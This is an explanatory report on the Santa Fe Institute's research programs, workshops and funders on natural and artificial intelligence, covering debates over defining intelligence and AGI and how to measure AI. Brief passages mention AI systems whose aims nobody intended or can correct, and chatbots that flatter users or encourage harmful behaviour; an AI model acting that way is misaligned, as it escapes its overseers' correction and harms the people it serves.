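# The Santa Fe Institute's research programs and workshops on natural and artificial intelligence

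## The Santa Fe Institute and how it studies and teaches AI

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) is a private, non-profit research and education center outside Santa Fe, New Mexico. Scientists, most of them from the nearby Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded it in 1984. Its researchers work on complexity science, the study of systems of many interacting parts, such as brains, ant colonies and economies, whose overall behavior is hard to infer from the parts. Since 2020, SFI has run projects, closed meetings and courses on what intelligence is in people, animals, groups and machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist on its resident faculty, has led most of them.

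### A university that became a meeting place

George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos, began weekly discussions with senior colleagues in 1982. According to SFI's own history, German's *Conception to birth*, they wanted a graduate university without departments, where people could work on problems that fell between the established sciences. The physicists David Pines and Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate, joined them. In May 1984 the group incorporated as the Rio Grande Institute, because a treatment center for alcoholics already held the name Santa Fe Institute. Cowan later bought the name for $5,000.

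The founders had no audience yet, so the physicist Herb Anderson proposed inviting the best scientists they could get to a workshop and asking what interested them. In Cowan's words, "We were picking the people, not the topics." About 90 percent of those invited accepted, and some 60 guests came to two workshops in the autumn of 1984. Money was harder to find. Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but the whole budget for 1985 was $83,000.

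The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) planned to have laboratories but never built any. In *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, the sociologist Li Vigni (2025) used the institute's archives to find out why. The 1984 bylaws provided for laboratories, and an early budget set aside $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms, but the founders never raised anything close to that amount. In 1993 SFI tried to buy a large house in a residential district, and some neighbors wrote to the newspapers about traffic and the loss of green space. The city allowed the purchase on conditions that included no student dormitories and no laboratories. SFI's vice president assured officials that the institute's experiments took place only on whiteboards and computers.

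Lack of money looks like a more important cause than the city's ban. Daniel Stein, a physicist who was at SFI in its early years, told Li Vigni that an experimental program would have cost far more than the founders could raise, and that the house "pretty much put an end to the whole debate." Several founders had also used computer simulation in nuclear research and wanted it at the center of the new institute from the start.

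The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) has no tenured posts and is largely a place for visitors. A small resident faculty and some postdoctoral researchers work there all year, while a much larger group of external professors hold jobs elsewhere and come for meetings. According to the institute's *SFI welcomes new 2025 External Professors* (2025), the external faculty links SFI to more than 70 institutions. The ten who joined that year included Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Much of the research starts in SFI's working groups, which are small, invitation-only meetings of researchers on one question.

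Li Vigni puts SFI's annual budget at about $12 million in 2019 and 2020, with roughly 2 percent spent on technology. After a 2013 renewal, SFI's computing cluster consisted of four machines that cost $50,000. Nobody trains a leading AI model on equipment like that, and SFI's researchers instead test models that companies have built, write theory, or bring people together to argue.

Li Vigni thinks SFI's founders set out to conquer the softer sciences for physics and never meant to learn from them. Mirta Galesic, a psychologist at SFI, told him in 2016 that for a long time she had "felt a bit embarrassed to be a psychologist" there. The AI work fits his description less well, because psychologists were supposed to do some of the teaching. The Santa Fe Institute's *Artificial intelligence* lists Galesic and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik among the collaborators on the institute's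 first large AI project, whose premise was that AI researchers had too shallow an idea of how natural intelligence works.

### Emergence, coarse-graining and the vocabulary of AI

Two ideas from complexity science recur in what SFI's researchers write about AI, and water in a pipe illustrates both. A liter of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and no computer could follow them all. A plumber has no need to. For slow, smooth flow through a narrow pipe, the volume of water that comes out each second is

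Q = πr⁴ΔP / (8μL)

where ΔP is the difference in pressure between the two ends, r and L are the pipe's radius and length, and μ is the viscosity, or thickness, of the fluid. Double the radius and sixteen times as much water comes out. No molecule appears anywhere in the formula.

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description of a system with a few summary variables that still predict what it does, as pressure and volume do here. A list of the positions of every billionth molecule would be much shorter than the full list, but it wouldn't qualify because the plumber couldn't use it to predict what the system does. A system with many parts shows emergence when it has higher-level properties that can be described and predicted without tracking every part. Pressure is an example, since a single molecule has none.

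People also use "emergence" more loosely. Li Vigni reports a common definition of emergent properties as those that nobody can deduce from the microscopic level. This is a stronger claim than the one about pipes, since physicists can derive a good deal about fluids from molecules. In AI, the word often means only that a model turned out to have an ability nobody had specifically trained it for. The difference matters for large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Companies usually train them further to follow instructions and reason. An ability can surprise a model's makers even when there is no compact higher-level description of how the model produces it, and Mitchell and two colleagues base a paper on this distinction.

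The terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "existential risk" come from outside SFI. AGI is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive abilities. Many AI companies name it as their goal, though it has no agreed definition. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who think AI poses such a risk mostly fear systems that are more capable than people and have aims that nobody intended and nobody can correct in time.

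### The people

Mitchell earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, with a program called Copycat that made analogies. According to her *Curriculum Vita*, she directed SFI's program on adaptive computation from 1992 to 1999, began teaching at Portland State University in 2004, and returned to SFI as a professor in 2020. She still studies abstraction and analogy, and much of her recent work tests whether LLMs can make analogies as people do.

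David Krakauer is SFI's president and a professor of complex systems there. In October 2026 he lectured in New York on a theme that runs through his writing on AI. As Rockefeller University's *The Material Nature of Human Intelligence* summarizes it, human intelligence is a joint product of the brain and material culture, so people solve problems partly by handing inference over to tools. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at the Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine, is a different person. Both have written about language models with Mitchell, and a citation to "Krakauer" can mean either. Melanie Moses, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, was Mitchell's co-investigator on the first of the grants below.

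### Who pays

Mitchell's list of grants gives the clearest public figures for AI research at SFI since 2020.

| Funder | Purpose | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Planning grant for the Foundations of Intelligence project | 2020–2022 | $499,918 |
| NSF | Ways to test AI systems on abstraction and analogy | 2021–2023 | $199,661 |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | How adaptive parts make up an intelligent whole | 2022–2026 | $280,929 (Mitchell's share) |
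| Sandia National Laboratories | Research on generative AI models | 2024–2026 | $603,881 (Mitchell's share) |
| NSF | A national research institute on AI assistants | 2025–2030 | About $800,000 (Mitchell's share) |

These total about $2.4 million over ten years, roughly a fifth of what SFI spends in a single year. Nearly two thirds comes from the NSF, the US government's main funder of basic science outside medicine. Sandia, a government laboratory, is best known for nuclear weapons engineering.

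The Templeton grant is the one closest to SFI's older interests. It deals with collective intelligence, in which interacting agents solve problems together that no member solves alone. SFI's *Building Diverse Intelligences Through Compositionality and Mechanism Design* examines how semi-independent, adaptive processes coordinate well enough to work as a single intelligent whole. The project's leaders planned a meeting for March 2026 to compare how this works in human communities, soft robots, institutions and language models.

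Private funders pay for many of the meetings. SFI trustee Daniel Tierney has funded the meetings on AGI and AI risk since 2024 through his firm Wicklow Capital. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, has supported several events on AI and society, one of them jointly with the Siegel Family Endowment. The AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-sponsored a meeting in June 2026.

Company sponsorship deserves some caution, since these meetings discuss how to judge the sponsors' own products. SFI's published accounts of the meetings don't seem deferential, though. At a 2025 meeting, SFI professor Chris Kempes told the company researchers that their field had made its most grandiose claims first and should either withdraw them or find new ways to measure what it claimed.

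### Complexity Explorer and the podcast

SFI teaches mainly through Complexity Explorer, a website with free online courses. Mitchell and Ginger Richardson, then SFI's vice president for education, began planning it in 2010. The John Templeton Foundation supported the launch in 2011 as part of a $5 million grant to SFI, and SFI opened the first course in 2013. According to SFI's *About Complexity Explorer*, more than 7,000 people enrolled in Mitchell's course, Introduction to Complexity, in its first year, and thousands more have enrolled each year since.

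The site offers courses, which have exams and lead to a certificate, and tutorials, which each cover a single technique. Learners can take most courses and most tutorials at their own pace.

Little of the catalogue is about AI. The only tutorial directly about it is Fundamentals of Machine Learning, by Artemy Kolchinsky and Brendan Tracey. In the Santa Fe Institute's *What's so special about Fundamentals of Machine Learning?* (2018), Kolchinsky explains that the tutorial grew out of a half-day workshop for non-scientists. Class Central's *Fundamentals of Machine Learning* describes it as an accessible account of how machine learning works, for people who have only a vague idea. There is also a lecture titled "Artificial Intelligence," in a set with others on pandemics and on crime and punishment.

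Other courses teach subjects related to AI. In Computation in Complex Systems, SFI professor Cris Moore teaches computational complexity, the theory of how hard problems are for any computer to solve. Simon DeDeo and David Kinney teach humanities scholars to analyze texts by computer. Both courses were open to new students in February 2026. In May, Anamaria Berea began a free course on agent-based modeling, which requires no programming experience. Students simulate many simple actors and watch what patterns result.

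SFI's public teaching on AI predates the language models that its researchers now mostly write about. The machine learning tutorial dates from 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Mitchell's newsletter is a better source for what people at SFI think of language models, as is *The Nature of Intelligence*, the 2024 podcast season in which she brought SFI's questions about minds and machines to a general audience.

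### Events for companies

SFI also runs a membership network for companies and other organizations, the Applied Complexity Network (ACtioN). AI has become a large part of the program. In 2024, scientists at Google DeepMind asked SFI how to evaluate AI models that act in the world rather than only answer test questions, which led to a three-day meeting in March 2025. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Measuring AI in the world* (2025), most of the leading AI companies sent people, and three DeepMind researchers helped organize it. Tina Eliassi-Rad, an external professor, argued there that testing the model alone is not enough. People change their behavior in response to an AI system and the system's makers respond to those people, so she argued that measurements have to include this feedback loop.

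One participant, who studies the social effects of AI at an AI company, described the meeting in The Point's *Complex Systems*. A professor presented a study of an AI that played a board game. She found that the program had memorized patterns rather than worked out compact rules for how the game worked, and she took this as evidence that it lacked real understanding. She also argued that completing tasks is not intelligence unless a system can move fluidly through the world and choose its tasks as a person does. The participant questioned both claims. She wondered why choosing tasks is not just another task, and whether people really think in clean abstractions or mostly in loose associations that they tidy up afterwards.

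Those are fair questions, and the meeting did not settle them. In SFI's report, a Meta scientist called the meeting a great success. According to the participant, the group argued for days about how to test AI but never explained why anyone should expect to measure an alien kind of mind when no test captures what is best in the human mind. Both accounts can be true. SFI is good at getting people from competing companies and distant disciplines to argue about definitions, but such meetings seldom produce a test that anyone can use right away.

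Later events have been more practical. In October 2025 SFI started the ACtioN Academy, a yearlong program for members with two meetings in person and six online. Half of the online sessions cover classic papers in complexity science and half work in progress. In December the external professor Scott Page led an online session on when AI adds value to a decision. The Santa Fe Institute's *ACtioN Academy engages industry leaders on AI and complexity* (2026) reports that the group discussed why people need to reason through a decision themselves before they can assess an AI's suggestion, and what to do when that suggestion differs from their own conclusion.

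The June 2026 meeting with Google DeepMind and OpenAI examined how AI affects human expertise and political responsibility when people and machines share decisions. A second meeting, on June 3–5, was for universities, churches, unions and similar bodies. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Epistemic Institutions in the Age of AI*, the organizers worried that AI would shift the work of educating and explaining from civil institutions to private companies, and proposed discussing open-source tools and common rules to counter that shift.

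For autumn 2026, SFI scheduled a September event on whether LLMs understand, another for ACtioN members called "The Agentic Age," and a closed symposium for members and trustees on October 23–24. The symposium's subject was agents, systems that act on their own over time. In SFI's *Agentic Technologies*, the organizers write that any agent needs a range of policies, or rules for acting, that it can search, a function that scores how well it is doing, and a way to generate new policies. A thermostat has a rule and a simple goal but cannot invent another rule. The organizers reserve the word "agentic" for systems whose invention is open-ended, a stricter standard than the software industry uses when it sells an "agent" that books flights or writes code.

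## The Foundations of Intelligence project, 2020–2022

SFI's first large AI project began as a plan for a much larger one, an AI research institute. In its 2019 call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, the National Science Foundation said it expected to fund up to six institutes and award about eight smaller grants for planning one. SFI won a $499,918 planning grant, which ran from October 2020 through September 2022, with Mitchell as lead and Moses as co-lead. In the grant's abstract, available on the research grant database Grantome, they promised public reports and a "detailed blueprint" for an AI institute that would study intelligence in nature and technology together.

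The project had five themes: a taxonomy of intelligence across disciplines; the development and life history of intelligent systems; concept formation, abstraction and analogy; collective intelligence; and evolutionary and co-evolutionary intelligence. The Santa Fe Institute's project site lists six workshops and has reports on four of them.

| Dates | Workshop | Report on the site |
|---|---|---|
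| March 15–19, 2021 | Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems | Yes |
| July 21–23, 2021 | Frontiers of Evolutionary Computation | Yes |
| August 31–September 2, 2021 | Collective Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems | Yes |
| February 28–March 4, 2022 | Real Patterns in Science and Cognition | No |
| March 30–April 1, 2022 | Can Algorithms Bend the Arc Toward Justice? | No |
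| April 12–15, 2022 | Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence | Yes |

The site shows no workshop on development and life history or on concept formation, abstraction and analogy, but speakers took up both subjects at the other meetings. Gopnik argued at the first workshop that the human life span solves a problem familiar from machine learning. An agent that sticks with what works may miss something better, while one that keeps experimenting gives up sure gains. In her account, children explore, younger adults exploit what they know, and grandparents pass knowledge on. At the collective intelligence workshop, Mitchell presented Copycat, the analogy program from her doctorate. Given that abc becomes aabbcc, the program has to work out what def becomes. Many small agents propose groupings and rules, at first largely at random, and a variable called temperature makes their choices less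 random as a coherent answer takes shape.

### Mitchell's five fallacies

SFI held the March 2021 workshop online and closed it to the public. The organizers asked fifteen speakers, from philosophy, neuroscience, sociology, computer science and other fields, how they defined intelligence. The workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), opens with a puzzle that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988. Computers could fairly easily be made to play checkers at an adult level, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

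Mitchell's talk offered an explanation. She thought people misjudge progress in AI because they hold five mistaken beliefs:

1. *Narrow AI is on a continuum with general AI.* If so, a better chess program is a step toward a general mind. Mitchell thought the two kinds of ability might be so different that advances in one do nothing for the other.
2. *Tasks that people find easy are easy for machines, and tasks that people find hard are hard for machines.* Yet computers beat grandmasters at chess while young children beat computers at common sense.
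3. *The everyday words for what a program does are accurate.* The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such words "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. Once people say that a program "reads," they tend to assume that it does what human readers do.
4. *Intelligence is all in the brain.* Mitchell didn't claim that anything mysterious exists outside it. Her point was that a brain works within a body and a particular environment, and that researchers who forget this expect machines to get common sense from data alone.
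5. *Intelligence can exist in a pure form,* without the limits, biases and goals of some particular agent. Human learning depends on curiosity, imitation and watching where other people look. Mitchell thought it hasty to dismiss these as human quirks, since any general intelligence might need something similar.

Decades of experience in AI supported her point about easy and hard tasks, but her argument about the body had weaker support. It relied on developmental psychology, which can show how children acquire common sense but not that machines can't acquire it another way.

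### Five accounts of intelligence

Mitchell gave her own tentative account, in which an intelligent system has a model of itself and its surroundings that it can use to predict what will happen. It can also affect the world by moving objects or changing what others think. Most important in her account is abstraction, the ability to draw a lesson from one situation and apply it to another that is similar in relevant ways.

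Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do." An insect larva can perform a useful task without understanding its purpose, which Dennett called competence without comprehension. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, can supply this kind of competence, but no single heuristic works for every problem a real agent meets. An intelligent agent has many heuristics, notices when the current one is failing, and chooses another wisely.

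David Krakauer was more willing to call a specialist intelligent. His example was the community of competitive Rubik's cube solvers. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so nobody can learn a separate solution for each. Blindfolded solvers must memorize the whole cube before they start. Sighted solvers can choose their moves by looking at only a few squares, a coarse-graining of the cube, though they need a more complicated set of rules. They can store those rules in long-term memory and practice until they follow them without thinking, and they make fewer errors.

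Krakauer concluded that intelligence is the acquisition of representations and rules that help solve problems. People often learn these from each other. Rubik's Cube solvers, for example, improve as a group in steps, as someone introduces a technique and the others take time to master it. Krakauer also reversed a phrase of Dennett's, describing experts as having a "learned incomprehension." A tennis champion can think about strategy because she no longer has to think about her strokes.

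Galesic objected to using people as the standard for intelligence. One of her examples was an experiment that gave pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem. A player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the player switch. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which is two times in three, but most people keep their first choice, and the pigeons did better. Galesic didn't think this made pigeons cleverer than people. She proposed judging each mental strategy by how well it fits an environment, and measuring the fit across environments that vary in risk, predictability and complexity. General intelligence would then be the ability to represent a problem well and pick a suitable strategy for it, which is close to Dennett's view.

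Moses compared intelligence to having good maps. An apple seed has, in effect, a map of the signs that it is time to germinate, and the map is valuable only where those signs are reliable. Biological intelligence, she argued, means having valuable maps, using them to increase fitness, and changing the world so that the maps become more valuable. An agent is generally intelligent if it has many maps, or maps that stay useful in many places. People also have a map of their own minds.

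These accounts diverge widely when applied to a hypothetical chess program that learned by playing against itself, beats every human player, and can do nothing except play chess. The comparison is this report's own, since none of the speakers worked through this example.

| Account | Is the program intelligent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Mostly no | It can simulate the board, but it has no model of itself and cannot apply what it learned to anything but chess |
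| Dennett | No | It is highly competent, but it applies the same method to every position and cannot step back to choose another |
| David Krakauer | Yes | It acquired representations and rules that make chess problems easier |
| Galesic | Yes in chess, no in general | Its strategy fits one environment extremely well, and it has no means of choosing strategies for others |
| Moses | Probably no | It has an excellent map of chess, but it has no fitness of its own for the map to increase |

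All five speakers could agree on every fact about this program and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so people can argue for a long time about whether AI is "really" intelligent without disagreeing about anything a machine does. Some of the accounts also depend on facts that can't be learned by watching the program play. If programmers had written all its rules by hand, the program would have acquired nothing. Krakauer would then have to change his answer even if every move stayed the same, but Galesic would have no reason to change hers.

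### Does intelligent behavior need a model of the world?

The fifteen speakers defined intelligence differently, but agreed that it takes several forms and that different fields can use different definitions. Several thought general intelligence involves a higher level of thought that selects or oversees other abilities. Many stressed that groups help their members learn, and can themselves be intelligent. The speakers largely accepted that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Dennett, Moses and the SFI professor David Wolpert also warned of risks from AI, a subject SFI took up in later meetings.

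Participants disagreed about the role of models. Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that even perception requires building a model. In one experiment, people shown a picture whose subject was hard to make out drew a jumble of abstract shapes. Once they recognized the subject, they drew something quite different and easy to identify. Jumping spiders look over their surroundings and plan a route to a reward, which Olshausen took as evidence that they don't simply react to whatever is nearest.

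John Krakauer responded by citing early experiments in which decapitated frogs still wiped irritants off their skin. When an experimenter amputated the wiping leg, the frogs used the other one. He concluded that a control policy, a mapping from states of the body to movements, can produce behavior that looks as if it needs reasoning. He wanted to reserve the word "model" for something an agent uses to simulate or predict, because otherwise any useful internal state would count as a model and the word would mean very little.

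This dispute is partly about vocabulary, since Krakauer granted that a control policy carries information about the problem in some sense, and partly about evidence. Flexible behavior is a natural test for a model, because an agent that can simulate should cope with situations it never practiced. The frog makes that test less convincing because it coped with losing a leg even though it had no brain to run a simulation. The participants didn't agree on which behaviors need a model. A similar question came up at SFI's 2025 meeting on measuring AI, about the board-game program that had memorized patterns.

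### Evolution, groups and bodies

The later workshops dealt with particular features of natural intelligence that AI might use. Evolutionary computation imitates natural selection by copying, varying and selecting candidate solutions to a problem. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) describes a simulation by Ken Stanley, then at OpenAI, in which mazes and maze solvers evolved together. A solver could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one solver got through it. Stanley limited how many solvers could reproduce by solving the same maze, so they couldn't all rely on the easiest one. Both populations grew more complex and more varied, although he hadn't programmed the simulation to reward variety.

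But the simulation could only produce mazes, whereas organisms can change their environment, as they did when photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen. Stanley regarded the simplicity of simulated environments as a major limit on such methods. Una-May O'Reilly of MIT used variety to train pairs of neural networks in which one generates images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Such pairs often get stuck, for example when one network does so much better that the other can't improve by small steps. O'Reilly spread many generators and discriminators across a grid and let them compete only with their neighbors, which made these failures much less common.

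Keeping interactions local also helped a swarm of robots. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) includes an account by the biologist and robotics researcher James Marshall of small robots that had to find the best home site in an arena. They usually found it when they could share information only with robots they met, but were much less likely to choose correctly when they could broadcast to the whole group. The biologist Anna Dornhaus reported a related trade-off in bees. A forager can wait for a scout to bring back news of food or go out and look for itself. Waiting works better in a large colony, where some scout is likely to find food quickly. Millhouse, a postdoctoral fellow at SFI, told the institute that he learned from several of the talks to tune both the agents and the conditions under which they interact.

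Marshall also explained when voting fails. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers. If each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one member. With a 60 percent chance each, three voters are right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

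and 101 voters are right about 98 percent of the time. The trouble is that there are two ways to be wrong. A meerkat on watch can miss a predator, which may be fatal, or raise a false alarm, which costs a short break in feeding.

In an invented example, each of 11 meerkats independently notices a real predator 30 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time. If the group flees only when a majority gives the alarm, it escapes about 8 percent of predators, compared with 30 percent for a single animal. If it flees after at least two alarms, it escapes about 89 percent, and it flees needlessly about once in every 200 times when there is no predator. Marshall showed that a group with a well-chosen threshold, called a quorum, does at least as well as its average member.

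The last workshop, in April 2022, came closest to SFI's current research on language models. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) describes how the cognitive scientists Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones tested three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3, on affordances, the ways in which a person can use a thing. In one test sentence, a man tired of blowing on coals grabbed either a rock or a newspaper to fan the flames. People see at once that a rock won't do. All three models struggled to tell suitable objects from unsuitable ones, though GPT-3 did best.

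Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was more hopeful about large models trained on broad data. He noted that blind children learn to use color words surprisingly well, so language must carry a good deal of information about things a learner has never seen. His Stanford colleague Chris Potts saw no reason in principle why such a model couldn't come to understand language. Potts asked what a model would learn from records of chess games alone, without the rules or the results. He thought it would learn a great deal but might need at least some signal of success, since a likely move is not always a good one. The organizers compared this to language models, which produced likely sentences largely regardless of whether they were true.

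Everyone at the workshop accepted that children's bodies and surroundings affect how they learn. The developmental psychologist Linda Smith had recorded what babies see and hear, and showed that crawling, walking and handling objects change the data they get. The participants disagreed about whether an AI could learn as well from recordings of such a child or would have to act for itself.

### Which claims about AI's limits have dated

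In May 2026 the Santa Fe Institute's project page still described the best AI systems as "far below the level of humans" on many core abilities. According to the page, they excel in narrow domains, largely lack common sense, and can't form abstract concepts or transfer knowledge fluidly. Much of this description is out of date. The same LLM can now write software, discuss a poem and prove new mathematical theorems, so "narrow" no longer fits. Current models also easily answer everyday questions like the one about the rock and the newspaper.

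This counts against Mitchell's 2021 doubt that machines could get common sense from data without much contact with the world. It doesn't fully refute her, because companies now also train models by trial and error on tasks, which is a form of interaction and gives them the signal of success that Potts had in mind. Her warning about narrow AI also still holds, since LLMs did not develop from chess programs.

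Two of the page's claims have held up better. One is that AI systems lack open-ended, lifelong learning. Companies still mostly train a model, release it and later replace it with another. The other claim, about abstract concepts, is still disputed. Mitchell's CV lists a 2026 paper with six co-authors, "Illusions of abstraction in contemporary AI."

### What became of the planned institute

SFI never got its own national AI institute. The project's site has the four workshop reports but no blueprint, and Mitchell's CV lists no later grant for such an institute. The AI Institutes directory of funded institutes lists none under the project's name, though it does list an AI Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence, which Columbia University leads. There is no public sign that SFI submitted a full proposal, but it may have, since the NSF doesn't publish the proposals it rejects.

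SFI's researchers instead joined institutes based at other institutions. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI researchers help lead national institutes on AI*, Mitchell is scientific co-director of the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), which Brown University leads with a five-year, $20 million NSF grant. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick heads ARIA. Brown University (2025) reports that the bank Capital One is contributing $1 million. Moses takes part through her own university. The University of New Mexico's *UNM joins Brown University in national institute focused on intuitive, trustworthy AI* (2025) names her and the law professor Sonia Gipson Rankin as leaders of its contribution. Cris Moore works with an institute on the foundations of machine learning at the University of Texas at Austin.

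Mitchell's share of ARIA is about $800,000, or 4 percent of the NSF grant. An institute of ARIA's size at SFI would have brought in some $4 million a year, a third of SFI's budget around the time the planning grant began. ARIA also has a more practical aim than the one Mitchell and Moses set out in 2020. It studies AI assistants for mental and behavioral health, where existing chatbots can flatter users or encourage harmful behavior, and plans to develop rigorous ways to evaluate them. But it keeps some of the original idea. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, whose director is one of ARIA's leaders, describes the study of human and machine cognition as complementary parts of ARIA's work.

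## Meetings since 2024 on AGI and the risks of AI

After the planning grant ended, Mitchell pursued the same questions in a series of closed meetings. In August 2024, she and Johns Hopkins neuroscientist John Krakauer led the first working group on "The Nature of Intelligence." According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Investigating the nature of intelligence* (2024), they planned six meetings over three years for neuroscientists, psychologists, linguists, philosophers and AI researchers. Krakauer hoped the group could find general principles of intelligence, since scientists can now examine many kinds of intelligent behavior in detail.

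The first meeting produced more disagreements than principles. Participants argued about how to distinguish reflexes from deliberate thought, which uses a model to predict what will happen. Krakauer and Olshausen had argued about the same distinction in 2021, when they discussed the frogs and the jumping spiders. The group also tried to distinguish language from thought and comprehension from competence, and discussed what would make a test of an LLM scientifically sound.

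The second meeting was in March 2025, according to Mitchell's CV. SFI also met with Google DeepMind that month about measuring AI, but that was a separate event with other organizers. The third meeting, from March 31 to April 2, 2026, was about AGI. There was no public sign of a fourth by early December, so the series will probably run past the planned three years.

### The argument at the AGI meeting

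The Santa Fe Institute's announcement promised a critical look at the definitions, assumptions and predictions in prominent writing on AGI and "superintelligence," meaning AI that far exceeds people. The participants' main complaint was about how AI companies think of intelligence. Put in order, the argument in the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) runs roughly like this:

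1. AI companies treat intelligence as a collection of small, separable tasks.
2. They track progress with benchmarks of human achievement, some of which follow the logic of IQ tests.
3. Cognitive scientists have a broader view. People also deal with each other, learn quickly from each other, work out how tasks fit together and act on the physical world. Researchers compare such abilities by experiment and avoid an overall definition of intelligence.
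4. High benchmark scores often don't hold up in the real world, and open-ended activities such as art and science are hard to reduce to tasks at all.
5. High scores on many tasks therefore don't show general intelligence.

SFI's account leaves the fifth step implicit. According to Mitchell, the participants agreed on a weaker claim, that much of the talk about AGI relies on an idea of intelligence that isn't necessarily central for researchers who study people and animals. An AI company could accept this claim without changing what it does. The group planned a position paper, which might make the stronger claim, but Mitchell's publication list of May 2026 doesn't include one, and there was no public sign of it by early December.

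The fourth step combines two kinds of claim. Mitchell's point about benchmarks could stop being true as AI systems improve, but Krakauer's point about art and science doesn't depend on which models are available. He objected to the companies' claim that AI will match the kind of human innovation that produced antibiotics and *Middlemarch*. Models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which is at least part of science, but people had posed those problems. It's hard to say what would show that a model was following its own curiosity.

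The third step also limits what the skeptics can claim. Researchers who decline to define intelligence as a whole can object that a benchmark leaves out important abilities, but they can't say how far any system is from general intelligence, or that it falls short.

### Vallor's case for dropping the concept

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who works on the ethics of AI, went further in a closed seminar on April 1, during the meeting. Her abstract, the Santa Fe Institute's *Getting the G out of AGI* (2026), challenges the coherence of the concept of general intelligence. She complained that policymakers around the world now talk as if preparing for AGI were their most important job. She wanted scientists to help drive the concept out of research and policy, as earlier scientists had driven out phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off,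 and the aether, a medium physicists once thought carried light.

Vallor would replace the question "When will AGI arrive?" with the question of which intelligent capabilities, human or nonhuman, people and the planet need to survive and flourish but don't already have.

The history of the term provides some of the best support for her view. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes dozens of conflicting definitions of intelligence and AGI. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, their critics largely accepted the account of what the model could do but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence, which more test results could not have settled.

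But the same paper compares general intelligence to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. The comparison counts against Vallor's view, because people have argued for centuries about what democracy is without concluding that they should stop using the word.

Phlogiston is also an odd precedent. Chemists gave it up because oxygen explained burning better, including why metals get heavier when they burn. Vallor's question may well be a better one for governments, but it isn't a rival theory of the same facts. Most people who talk about AGI use the term to name a target rather than to explain anything, and a vague target can still be useful.

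A less drastic remedy is to say which kind of AGI one means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of concepts with different consequences for strategy. A system that could do almost all remote office work would matter to a finance ministry whether or not it matched an educated adult on every psychological test. Vallor could reply that people this specific no longer need the word "AGI." That seems right, though it makes her proposal more about clarifying language than exposing a scientific error.

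*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that psychologists who study mental tests do have a definition of general intelligence, which AI researchers have largely ignored.

### Definitions that draw on psychology

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed defining AGI as an AI system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of ten domains of ability, including reasoning, memory and perception, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They also adapted their tests from ones that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both models are now old, so the scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current AI.

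Hendrycks and his co-authors answer the charge that nobody defines AGI with psychology in mind, but their definition won't satisfy the SFI group because it borrows from mental testing, the part of psychology the group trusted least. A single percentage can also mislead. Suppose the ten domains count equally and a system gets full marks in nine and zero in long-term memory. It would score 90 percent even though it couldn't remember what a colleague taught it the day before.

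*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes a profile of scores instead of a total. All 13 authors did the work at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who was among the first to use the term AGI. The paper is dated March 16, two weeks before the SFI meeting. Its lead author, Ryan Burnell, had written with Mitchell in 2023 about how researchers should report the results of AI evaluations.

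The paper divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The proposed test then has three stages:

- Researchers give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party audits the results.
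- A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
- For each faculty, the researchers work out what percentage of those adults the system beats.

A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half the people sampled on each one. According to the paper, a system that scored well below the median on even one faculty would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

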